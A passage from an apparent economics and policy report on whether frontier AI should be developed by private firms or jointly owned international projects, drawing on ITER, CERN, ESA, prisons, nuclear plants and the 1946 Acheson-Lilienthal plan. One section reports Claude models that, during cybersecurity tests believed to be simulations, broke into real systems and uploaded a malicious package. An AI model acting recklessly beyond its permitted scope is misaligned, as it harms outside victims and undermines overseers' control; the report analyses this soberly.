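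*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests several ways to raise more money. AI companies could jointly own a non-profit insurer, as American nuclear operators do, or sell catastrophe bonds to investors. The law could also make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do. The developer that caused the accident would not pay more, however, unless the others could charge it for being careless.

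Besides monetary penalties, Shavell considers prison sentences and making a firm's owners or business partners liable if they can control what it does. Under such liability, Google and Amazon might have to watch the laboratories they supply. But a penalty works only on people and firms that the enforcer can reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that contracts bind laboratories least in the cases where they are most needed, because a laboratory told to stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work to another jurisdiction. It recommends that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers deal only with laboratories that accept supervision.

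Trout himself doubts that limited wealth is the main reason for carelessness. He thinks Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. His intuition is weak evidence about damage in the trillions, but it suggests that something other than the fear of fines drives their decisions. He thinks the main influence is competition.

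### Customers, rivals and joint owners

The model has one facility and one buyer, so it leaves out competition, which Hart and colleagues discuss separately. If customers could judge quality for themselves and choose among perfectly competitive suppliers, private owners would behave ideally, because any harm to quality would reduce the price they could charge.

Trout argues that AI customers reward some kinds of safety. Hallucinations, for example, make a model less useful, so a company that got rid of them would win business. Protection against a rare catastrophe gives a company no such clear advantage. In the example, private ownership would remain better until θ reached about 0.77 if customers paid in full for improvements in quality, but only until about 0.11 if nobody paid for them. The case for private development is therefore strong for everyday reliability and weak for protection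 against disasters.

Rivalry also makes time more valuable. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that extra safety testing could harm its competitive position. Suppose each saving is worth 50% more to a private owner because it helps her overtake a rival. The rival loses that extra value, so it doesn't count in the total surplus. The owner then puts nine units of effort into cutting costs instead of four. When θ is 0.2, the surplus falls from 5.4 to 3.6. The value of θ at which public ownership becomes better falls from 0.63 to about 0.28.

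The race reduces the surplus even more under inspection. With θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, the surplus under private ownership drops from 2.52 to −0.08. Fines would have to be 1.6 times the harm to offset the race completely. Delaying every developer equally, or creating an exclusive project, would address the race more directly.

The model has a single government, but a jointly owned project would have several owners. Suppose nine member states each had to approve any change, and they and an irreplaceable manager split the gains equally. The manager would get a tenth instead of half and would make much less effort. When θ is 0.8, the surplus would fall from 3.12 to 0.79, only a little more than the 0.6 under an unregulated private owner. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make everyday decisions alone, which would avoid this problem. But shortening a test might well count as an everyday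 decision, and then the other members would have no say.

The model also assumes that the government can see what the manager does. Member states can't veto a harmful saving if their officials don't notice that the staff have skipped a test. The manager would then cut corners much as a private owner would, so a joint project would need inspectors inside its own laboratory as well as outside.

Finally, the government in the basic model wants whatever is best for society. Hart and colleagues relax this to allow for corruption, which weakens the case for private ownership, and for patronage, which strengthens it. Even an honest government may care only about its own citizens. Suppose that θ is 2 and that a quarter of the harm falls on the country that owns the project. A saving of 1 would then do harm of 2, but the country would bear only 0.5 of it, so it would approve savings that made the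 world worse off. With a λ of 0.5, the surplus would be 0.69, compared with 1.75 if the owners took all the harm into account. If more countries were owners, more of the harm would fall on people with a vote, but more governments would have to agree.

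## Innovation and cost in jointly owned research projects

In the incomplete-contracts model, a manager who works for several governments has little reason to look for improvements, because each government takes part of the gain. Governments have jointly owned large research projects since the 1950s, and the record of those projects gives some idea of whether a jointly owned AI project would innovate less than private laboratories.

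CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. ITER is a reactor under construction in southern France that should show whether nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. The European Space Agency (ESA) has 23 member states. Its Ariane 6 rocket is the closest parallel to frontier AI because it had a private competitor that moved quickly.

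| | LHC | ITER | Ariane 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator at approval, with an expected overrun of 480 million by 2001 | €23.3 billion for Europe's share of construction, in 2025 prices | About €4 billion to develop |
| Delay | Planned for 2005, first beams in 2008, high-energy collisions in 2010 | First operation planned for 2018, research now due to start in 2034 | First flight planned for 2020, flew in 2024 |
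| Procurement | Mostly central purchases from the lowest suitable bidder | Mostly components that the members make themselves | Contracts in proportion to members' payments |
| Result | Discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 | Still under construction | A working rocket, but not a reusable one |

CERN bought most of the accelerator itself. It generally took the lowest suitable bid, but a company from a member state with few contracts could win by matching that price if its original bid was no more than 20% higher. In 2001 a review found that the accelerator was heading for a cost overrun of about 18%. The members were cutting CERN's budget at the time and did not cover the whole overrun, so CERN put off the opening by two years, cut other research and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank.

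### How in-kind contributions raised ITER's cost

ITER's costs have grown much more. In 2001 planners expected the whole reactor to cost €5.9 billion in 2008 prices, and Europe's 45% of that would have been about €2.7 billion. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's contribution, put the European share of construction at €16 billion in the same prices. That is roughly a sixfold increase after inflation, though the comparison is rough because the new figure includes the agency's running costs. The American share rose from $1.1 billion in a 2005 estimate to $3.9 billion in 2014, according to the American Institute of Physics.

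The other six members (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) each bear about 9% of the construction cost. All seven contribute mainly by delivering components and buildings rather than money. ITER credits a member with a fixed value for each component it delivers, whatever the component cost to make. Each member therefore pays for its own suppliers' overruns and has good reason to control them.

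Many of the problems arise when components from different members have to fit together. Europe and South Korea are making the nine steel sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, the chamber where fusion will take place. Nuclear Engineering International reports gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres along edges that workers have to weld together. Cooling pipes also cracked, so engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of them and lift a 440-tonne module back out of the reactor pit. A private company could have run into the same defects in such a new kind of machine, but it would probably have contracted directly with the manufacturers, whereas ITER's managers had to work through the members' agencies.

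Design changes are awkward for the same reason. If the managers change one component, several agencies may have to renegotiate with their suppliers. Fusion for Energy says such changes were "a major problem" in previous years. A central reserve fund now pays for the changes that ITER's managers request.

Members also bargain over who makes what, because they want their own industries to learn the technology. ITER's latest plan requires 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. According to the European Court of Auditors, Fusion for Energy offered to build as many as 16 of them if it could pay less cash. When Europe transferred some of its earlier work to Japan, Japan asked for another €75 million.

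In-kind contributions also make it hard to find out what the project costs. A 2016 review arrived at €4.6 billion, but Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* notes that this figure left out the members' components, which make up more than 80% of the total. In 2024, ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, announced a further delay and an extra €5 billion in costs but declined to give a total because the funding was so complex, according to Physics World.

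In-kind work can succeed. Universities and laboratories in many countries built the LHC's large particle detectors this way, and physicists used them to discover the Higgs boson. The groups that built the detectors wanted the data, so they had a strong reason to make their parts work together.

### Proportional return at the European Space Agency

ESA collects money from its members and spends most of it on contracts with their companies. Under its rule of proportional return, each country should get back roughly what it put in. ESA tracks this with a return coefficient:

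return coefficient = share of contracts won / share of contributions paid

A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. If a country's coefficient falls too low, ESA has to give it more work. Suppose a French company would make a part for €80 million and an Italian one for €100 million. If Italy is short of contracts, ESA may have to pay the extra €20 million. The Italian company also has less reason to keep its price down if no other Italian company can do the work.

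Spreading work across more contractors also makes a project harder to coordinate. If every contractor has to deal with every other, there are 10 relationships to manage among 5 contractors and 190 among 20.

Ariane 6 shows how a jointly owned project can fall behind a quick competitor. ESA's members approved the rocket in 2014 and designed it to fly only once. A year later, the American company SpaceX landed the main stage of a Falcon 9, and it soon began reusing such stages. Ariane 6 first flew four years late, and by then ESA had been paying SpaceX to launch some of its spacecraft. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the first Falcon 9 by its traditional methods would have cost it about $4 billion, whereas SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

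Joint ownership may not be the main reason for the gap. NASA's large rocket, the Space Launch System, belongs to a single government and was also years late and very expensive. NASA was a major customer of SpaceX, so SpaceX's success is better evidence for combining private ownership with public money than for private ownership alone.

Proportional return may be necessary to get governments to pay at all. ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion in November 2025, and they might have offered less without contracts for their own companies. The agency has also done excellent science under this rule. It put a lander on a comet in 2014, and its Gaia telescope mapped nearly two billion stars.

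### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed in the 1970s that socialist governments nearly always rescued state companies that lost money. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had less reason to control costs or turn down bad projects.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed why even a sensible funder may behave this way. Suppose a project is expected to cost 10 and produce benefits worth 15. After the funder has spent 10, the managers announce that they need another 10. The project will now lose 5 overall, and the funder would not have started it at a cost of 20. But the first 10 is already spent, so spending another 10 to get 15 is better than stopping. Managers who foresee this can start with an unrealistically low estimate.

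In June 2024, the council of ITER, the international fusion project, told managers to start working to a new plan before approving its cost. By the end of 2025, Fusion for Energy, which manages the EU's contribution, had paid €12.2 billion towards commitments that it expected to reach €27.6 billion, including some work outside ITER. The new plan also made the project look better. ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and below expected spending, but only compared with the 2024 plan. Construction has since made real progress, and in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine vessel sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

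Joint owners can fund a project generously over its life and still leave it short of money in a given year. The EU cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021–27 by about €1 billion, or 19%. France, which hosts ITER, reduced its payment for 2024 from €126.6 million to €60 million and promised to make up the difference later. Such cuts can raise the final cost by delaying the project, which then has to pay its staff for longer.

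A single owner can find it easier to cancel a project than joint owners do. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been bigger than the LHC, after spending about $2 billion on it. Members of a treaty organisation would have to agree to cancel, and each has companies that would lose work. A member can leave by itself, but the others may then pay more to keep the project going.

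Private AI developers usually face a harder budget constraint, because investors can refuse to pay for another training run. That constraint may weaken if a company becomes so important that its government would rescue it. An exclusive international project would have a very soft budget constraint, since cancelling it would leave its members with no frontier developer. Member governments might also find it hard to abandon a dangerous model after spending hundreds of billions on it.

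### Studies of public and private companies

Economists have also compared public and private ownership in ordinary industries. In their 2001 research review, *From State to Market*, William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private companies were more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Megginson and two colleagues had earlier followed 61 companies in 18 countries before and after governments sold them, and found that most became more profitable and productive.

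In *Is public ownership or privatisation better?* (World Inequality Lab, 2025), Ewan McGaughey, a law professor at King's College London, disputes this for industries that newcomers can't easily enter. He thinks private ownership works well for businesses such as restaurants, because rivals can open their own. He favours public ownership where one company controls a network or where the necessary skills are very scarce.

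McGaughey rejects Hart and colleagues' account of private innovation as "evidence-free". He points out that private contractors' employees have, by default, no more reason to innovate than public employees do. This applies to AI laboratories too, though many of their researchers own shares. He also argues that a government could offer its staff the same authority and rewards by contract. This argument is weaker, because the theory is about improvements that nobody can describe in a contract beforehand. In the model, an irreplaceable public manager tries as hard to improve quality as a private owner does, so the theory does not imply that private owners always innovate more, as he suggests it does.

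McGaughey's own evidence is from water, railways, electricity and the internet, mostly in wealthy countries, and he finds that publicly owned services usually do better than private ones. For each industry he compares prices and one measure of quality, such as the share of railway track that is electrified. In the United Kingdom, where most water companies are private, water costs more than in nearly every other country in the comparison, and the bathing water is worse.

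These comparisons can't show that ownership caused the difference. They cover a single date and don't adjust for wealth, geography or subsidies. A subsidised train fare can be low even if the railway is expensive to run. McGaughey attributes high rail costs in Norway and Ireland to their sparse populations, and says that research needs more than "static snapshots". He quotes an article by Shleifer that appeals to empirical studies, but he does not examine those studies.

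Studies that follow companies over time are better evidence about efficiency, but they have weaknesses too. Governments choose which companies to sell, and often open the market to competition at the same time. Profits can also rise at the expense of workers or customers. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes studied privatisation in Mexico and attributed about a third of the rise in profits to savings on the wages of workers who lost their jobs, a tenth to higher prices, and most of the rest to productivity.

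Neither McGaughey's figures nor most privatisation studies measure invention. Faster internet can come from more investment in known technology. A company can also become more profitable by cutting research, and Tooraj Jamasb and Michael Pollitt found in 2008 that electricity companies spent much less on research after governments opened their markets. So the evidence gives some reason to expect a public AI project to be less efficient, but little indication of whether it would produce fewer new ideas.

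McGaughey's test is inconclusive for AI. Frontier training needs enormous capital and rare skills, which supports public ownership. But several companies compete fiercely to do it, and competition is his reason for favouring private ownership. An exclusive project would end that competition and leave its owners with no rival laboratory to compare it with.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The LHC had a scientific rival in the Tevatron, an American collider, but no commercial one. The European auditors warn that competing fusion projects could make ITER less relevant. A jointly owned AI laboratory would be in a position closer to that of Ariane 6, because without a ban on outside training it would have several fast rivals from the first day.

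Computing hardware should be easier to pool than reactor parts. Chatham House notes that AI chips are modular, so a data centre could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did. A data centre can start work before all its halls are finished, whereas ITER needs all nine sections of its vessel. Members would also buy chips that manufacturers already mass-produce.

Europe's shared supercomputers show that politics can still hamper jointly owned projects. In 2024 they had about 32,000 AI chips across eight machines, according to the International Centre for Future Generations, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. Because Europe had spread its investment over many sites, no single site could buy more than about 5,000 next-generation chips. The body that runs the supercomputers was also meant to raise €900 million from private partners for 2021–27. By the end of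 2024 it had raised 0.3% of that, according to a 2025 article in the news outlet Science|Business on the EU auditors' findings.

A jointly owned project would need more than extra chips to keep up. The International Centre for Future Generations calls growth in compute the most important cause of AI progress up to 2024. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost users 100 to 200 times less than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with apparently similar performance. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, but a fall that large suggests much better algorithms. Kaplan has since written that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

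These two claims are compatible, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A joint project could buy that compute, but it would still need people who knew which experiments to run, and it would have to compete with other employers for them. Only 71% of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and leading companies have offered some researchers millions of dollars in shares. Chatham House warns that public bodies may attract fewer researchers if they can't work on the most capable systems. A joint project that fell behind could therefore lose staff, which would slow it further.

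Physicists who wanted to study the highest-energy collisions had to go to CERN, which helped it recruit and keep them. An exclusive AI project would have the same advantage if the ban on training models outside it worked. A joint laboratory with private competitors would have to match their pay and compute.

### When slower progress helps

Advocates of international ownership can accept much of this criticism, because many of them, including MAGIC's designers, want slower progress.

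The physics projects are some evidence that an owner without close rivals can be careful. In September 2008, nine days after the LHC's first beams, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets. CERN spent over a year on repairs and then ran the machine at about half its intended energy. ITER's managers gave up on their 2025 start partly because keeping to it would have meant running the reactor with known defects. A company that expected a rival to launch first might have taken the risk.

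Only some kinds of delay give people more time to make a model safe. If a project spends six months testing a finished model, its staff learn something about the danger. They have no new model to test if the project's members spend six months arguing over which of them gets a data centre. Outside researchers could still use that time, provided that AI elsewhere wasn't advancing just as fast.

Bureaucratic delay also uses up the lead that a project needs for deliberate pauses. Suppose a project starts 12 months ahead of outsiders but moves at three-quarters of their speed. It loses three months of its lead every year, so after two years it can pause for only six months before the outsiders catch up, and after four years it has no lead left. Even a slow project would extend its lead if a ban and chip controls kept outsiders slower still.

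The harm from slowness therefore depends on the plan. It would be smallest in an exclusive project with a well-enforced ban. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI leaves some countries outside, so the project would have to move quickly most of the time to be able to stop when it mattered. The bridge-power laboratory would start behind the American and Chinese developers and put no limits on them, so delays would leave it further behind.

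## Whether private owners cut safety more than public ones

How fast an owner moves does not determine how careful it is. The incomplete-contracts model predicts that private owners will save money in ways that lower quality without breaking the contract. Researchers have looked for this in prisons, nuclear power stations and utilities, with mixed results.

### Private prisons

Hart and colleagues had little evidence from prisons to test their model on. American private prisons were about 10% cheaper per prisoner than public ones. Public guards earned roughly 15% more than private guards, and labour made up two-thirds of the cost, so wages alone could explain the saving. Some of the wage gap was a union premium, and some arose because the companies hired less qualified people.

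Prison contracts were detailed on some subjects and vague on others. They could require a company to meet standards from the American Correctional Association, which had 463. The food standards covered calories and the time between meals. The staffing standards required 120 hours of training in a guard's first year, but specified little about how good the training or the guards should be.

In Tennessee, state evaluators compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. Its guards used force 30 times, compared with 4 and 6 times at the public prisons. The evaluators played this down because the prisons might have recorded incidents differently, and they rated all three highly.

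A detention centre in New Jersey turned out much worse. Esmor won the contract to run it for the US immigration service with a low bid based on low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers Esmor should hire, but still allowed it to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Esmor had also given its guards less training than the contract required, and the immigration service had not done all it could to enforce the contract. Better enforcement could have fixed the training, but the contract allowed the hiring, which was the kind of saving described in the model.

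Hart and colleagues admitted that nobody had systematic evidence on quality. Five years later the legal scholar Alexander Volokh (2002) took a more favourable view of private prisons. None of the more rigorous studies he reviewed found lower average quality in private prisons, and most found that they did better on most measures. But few studies were rigorous, and none seriously accounted for differences in staffing levels or prisoners' ages. Private prisons also seem to have received somewhat less violent prisoners, which would make their results look better.

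Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, avoided this problem by using changes in the number of private prison beds in Mississippi. The state opened, expanded and closed private prisons between 1996 and 2004 and filled new private beds within about two weeks, so a prisoner's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on how many beds happened to open during the sentence. Using data on 26,593 prison terms, Mukherjee estimated that prisoners who spent time in a private prison served about 90 extra days, or 4.8% of their sentence. The state paid the companies for each occupied bed per day, so the extra days cancelled about half of the 10% saving that private operators were required to offer.

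The companies could not extend anyone's stay directly, because a state parole board decided when to release prisoners. But the board considered prisoners' conduct, and 46% of those in private prisons had at least one recorded violation, compared with 18% in public prisons. After Mukherjee adjusted for differences between the prisoners, the gap was 9 to 14 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study. She could not use the same method because the conduct records began in 2000, after most of the private beds had opened.

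More violations might mean harsher conditions or stricter record-keeping. In *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), an interview with the American Economic Association, Mukherjee suggests that private prisons lose guards quickly and that inexperienced guards report more violations. Private guards in Mississippi earned about $35,000 a year and public ones $50,000. If she is right, the companies saved on staffing, which the contract left to them, while prisoners and taxpayers bore the harm. The companies also gained from the harm because they were paid for the extra days prisoners served.

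Rehabilitation is even harder to write into a contract than safety, and Mukherjee found no clear difference between private and public prisons in how often prisoners reoffended. About 25% of all the prisoners committed a new felony within three years. She estimated that private prisons increased this rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1, so they could have reduced reoffending considerably or made it much worse.

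Better contracts seem to help. *Can Imprisonment be Cheaper?* (Kantorowicz, 2014) describes how England and Wales set measurable targets, station state supervisors inside private prisons and withhold fees for poor performance. Most studies there find private prisons cheaper, and some find their services at least as good, though security still seems better in public ones. American contracts often require a state monitor too, but because of the cost, states rarely provide one. France keeps its guards in public employment and pays companies their costs plus a profit for services such as food and health care. The services are better, but between 1999 and 2003 these prisons cost 8 to 33% more than comparable public ones. As the model would predict, the companies don't cut costs, because they gain nothing by doing so.

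### Nuclear reactors under new owners

In the late 1990s many American states began to deregulate electricity, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The sellers were mostly private companies too, so the sales mainly changed the owners' incentive to save money, not whether the owners were public or private. A regulated utility could pass its costs on to customers, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept what they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

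The new owners ran the reactors harder. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) used 40 years of records and found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in operating performance. Most of the gain came from shorter outages, which could be a bad sign because an owner can also shorten outages by skimping on maintenance.

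Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested for this by comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't. The estimated effect of a sale on, say, the number of fires is

(sold reactors after − sold reactors before) − (unsold reactors after − unsold reactors before)

Subtracting the second difference removes any trend that affected all American reactors. Hausman looked at fires, unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

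Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in its data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. With so few events, both could have missed a small decline.

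Hausman thinks the new owners were careful because accidents cost them money. Picker writes in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* that an extra hour of operation earned a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. A regulator who closed a reactor for 30 days would therefore cost its owner about $86 million, far more than most skipped repairs could save. Hausman warns that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close plants. The result might also not hold at a plant about to shut for good, because its owner would have little future profit to protect.

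None of these measures directly shows the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman assumes that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disastrous one. That is plausible, but an owner might prevent the small failures that interrupt production and still neglect a backup system that it almost never needs.

### Public utilities that break the rules

American air and water laws apply to both public and private facilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well the two groups complied. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, 89% of them public. Their estimates adjust for state, year, local incomes and some features of each facility, including a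 measure of size.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| High-priority air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely |
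| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

The differences in compliance are small in absolute terms. In a given year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to all air polluters in the federal records, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Governments may also end up running facilities that are harder to keep within the rules. The figure for testing and reporting is the most informative because a utility's managers control whether it takes its water samples on time but can't always control the quality of the river.

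Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A fine on a public utility comes out of public money, and no regulator can realistically close a city's only water supplier. Public bodies can also get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption through legislation. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

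*Regulating Government*, by Davies and Probst, reports that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. That share depends partly on how many major facilities governments run, but they also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to be in breach. They describe the Department of Energy's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problems. An international AI project would be more like those sites than like a city waterworks, because governments would be developing a dangerous technology that they considered vital to their security.

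### Why the results differ

| Case | What researchers could measure | What the authorities could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prisons in Mississippi | Time served and conduct violations, but only roughly rehabilitation | End the contract | Longer stays and more violations than in public prisons |
| Nuclear reactors sold to power producers | Malfunctions, fires and radiation exposure, but not the risk of catastrophe | Close the reactor | No worse than at unsold reactors, and perhaps better |
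| Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Breaches of written rules | Fine the facility, but seldom close it | More violations than at private ones |

Profit-seeking owners did best where someone counted the failures and the owner lost money from them. Mississippi paid private prison operators for occupied beds regardless of how good the guards were. Volokh argues that a government can replace a private operator more easily than it can discipline its own prison staff. This helps only if officials use that power, and they were slow to do so at Esmor's detention centre.

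The comparison of utilities tests whether owners obey written rules, whereas Hart's theory is about what the rules leave out. A private power plant could meet every emissions limit and still save money in harmful ways that the Clean Air Act did not cover. Konisky and Teodoro's results therefore do not refute the theory, but they do undermine the assumption that a publicly owned project would at least follow its own safety rules. The government vetoes harmful savings in Hart's model, but in practice a public manager with a tight budget may put off safety work, and the governments that own the facility may not want to punish it.

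An exclusive international AI project would be especially hard to punish, because its members would pay any fine themselves and would be very reluctant to close it. They could still dismiss its managers or halt a particular training run. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes giving a minority the power to switch off the data centres, which would be a stronger threat if the minority were willing to use it.

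A licensing authority could threaten a private developer with a shutdown, much as the nuclear regulator threatens a power company. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, each day with all its models offline would cost it about $220 million in sales. But a reactor fault often shuts the reactor down, so the owner loses money even if no inspector notices, whereas a model with a hidden flaw can keep earning money. The developer may also have released the model sooner by skipping the test that would have found the flaw. Private AI developers will have the incentives of Hausman's reactor owners only if inspectors can find careless work before it does harm.

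### Anthropic's test incidents and training delay

The evidence on AI developers in 2026 comes from single cases rather than large samples. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

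A licence can hardly list every precaution for a hacking test or specify how thoroughly the developer should investigate a model's reasoning after something goes wrong. Contracts leave out this kind of safety work. Anthropic did some of it badly, failing to isolate the tests, and some of it well, investigating afterwards and publishing an unflattering judgement of its own models.

The incidents do not show that Anthropic was cutting corners. From outside, a mistake made to save time looks much like one a careful team could have made, and government laboratories misconfigure computers too. Publishing the findings is some evidence of good faith, although the victims might have discovered the break-ins anyway.

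Four incidents also don't give a failure rate without the number of comparable tests Anthropic ran. Four would be 0.4% of 1,000 tests but 0.004% of 100,000. Even a reliable rate would need a comparison. Hausman could compare sold reactors with unsold ones, and Konisky and Teodoro could compare thousands of public and private facilities under the same law. No jointly owned laboratory is training frontier models, so nobody can say whether one would have isolated its tests better.

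In November Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

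A private owner who cared only about profit and expected no penalty would have little reason to delay training while its rivals carried on. The delay is therefore a counterexample to the claim that competition always forces private developers to put speed first. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

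The small effect makes the delay weaker evidence of restraint, since Anthropic may be giving up little of its competitive position. Better security also protects the company's own property. A pause would be stronger evidence if it let a competitor overtake Anthropic, or if it lasted until the company had solved a particular safety problem, however long that took. Because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time, whereas a developer whose licence required a pause would need the authority's permission to resume.

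Anthropic's delay may have been possible because its founders can outvote the other shareholders, rather than because the company is privately owned. The founders can accept a delay that the others dislike. A company with the same business but more impatient owners might have started training in November.

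## Nuclear and chemical arms control: what ownership and inspection achieved

Arms control is a harder test of inspection than prisons or power stations. Prison companies and power station operators mostly break rules to save money or effort, while a government with a secret weapons programme sets out to deceive its inspectors. Arms control also produced the best-known plan for international ownership, a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for atomic bombs. The plan failed, and governments later set up an inspection system instead. Some also became joint owners of nuclear fuel or of the plants that make it.

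### Why the 1946 planners gave up on inspection

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They were David Lilienthal, the chairman, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Historians usually call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It explains that the consultants began by trying to design a good inspection system. Within two months they agreed unanimously that inspection could not provide security if countries kept their own nuclear plants.

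Peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that generates electricity from uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If a treaty banned only weapons, a country could lawfully build nearly everything it needed for one, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended. They would need to watch every stage from the mine onwards. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium-enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Inspectors would also have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked.

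The consultants doubted that good people would work as inspectors. Inspectors would need to know as much as the plant's operators, but they would spend their time auditing and looking for bad faith, with "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind, and its inspectors would not know what to look for if somebody invented a new way to enrich uranium.

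Rivalry would make all this worse. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too, so two countries could end up racing only because each feared the other would. The inspectors' questions would remind everyone of the suspicion. The consultants thought that no amount of technical skill could give countries enough confidence while all of them ran plants they could quickly convert to making bombs.

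### How ownership would make violations obvious

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else, some of it under licence. For example, they could do medical research, operate small research reactors, and run power stations on "denatured" fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's plants and half from licensed ones.

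Under this plan nobody would have to prove what a plant was for. If a country opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be the violation, and the consultants call it a "red light" for other governments. Some invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose 5% of countries are cheating. If every country may run its own plants, inspectors might find a suspicious discrepancy in 90% of the cheating countries but also in 10% of the honest ones. The probability that a country with a discrepancy is cheating is then

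(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Now suppose that only the authority may run plants. Its surveyors find a secret plant in just 30% of the cheating countries, but they mistake something innocent for one in only 0.1% of the honest countries. The probability becomes

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.94

The surveyors in this example miss most of the cheats, but other governments can act on the ones they find. The consultants were more optimistic because they thought an entire secret programme, from mining to bomb-making, would be too big to hide.

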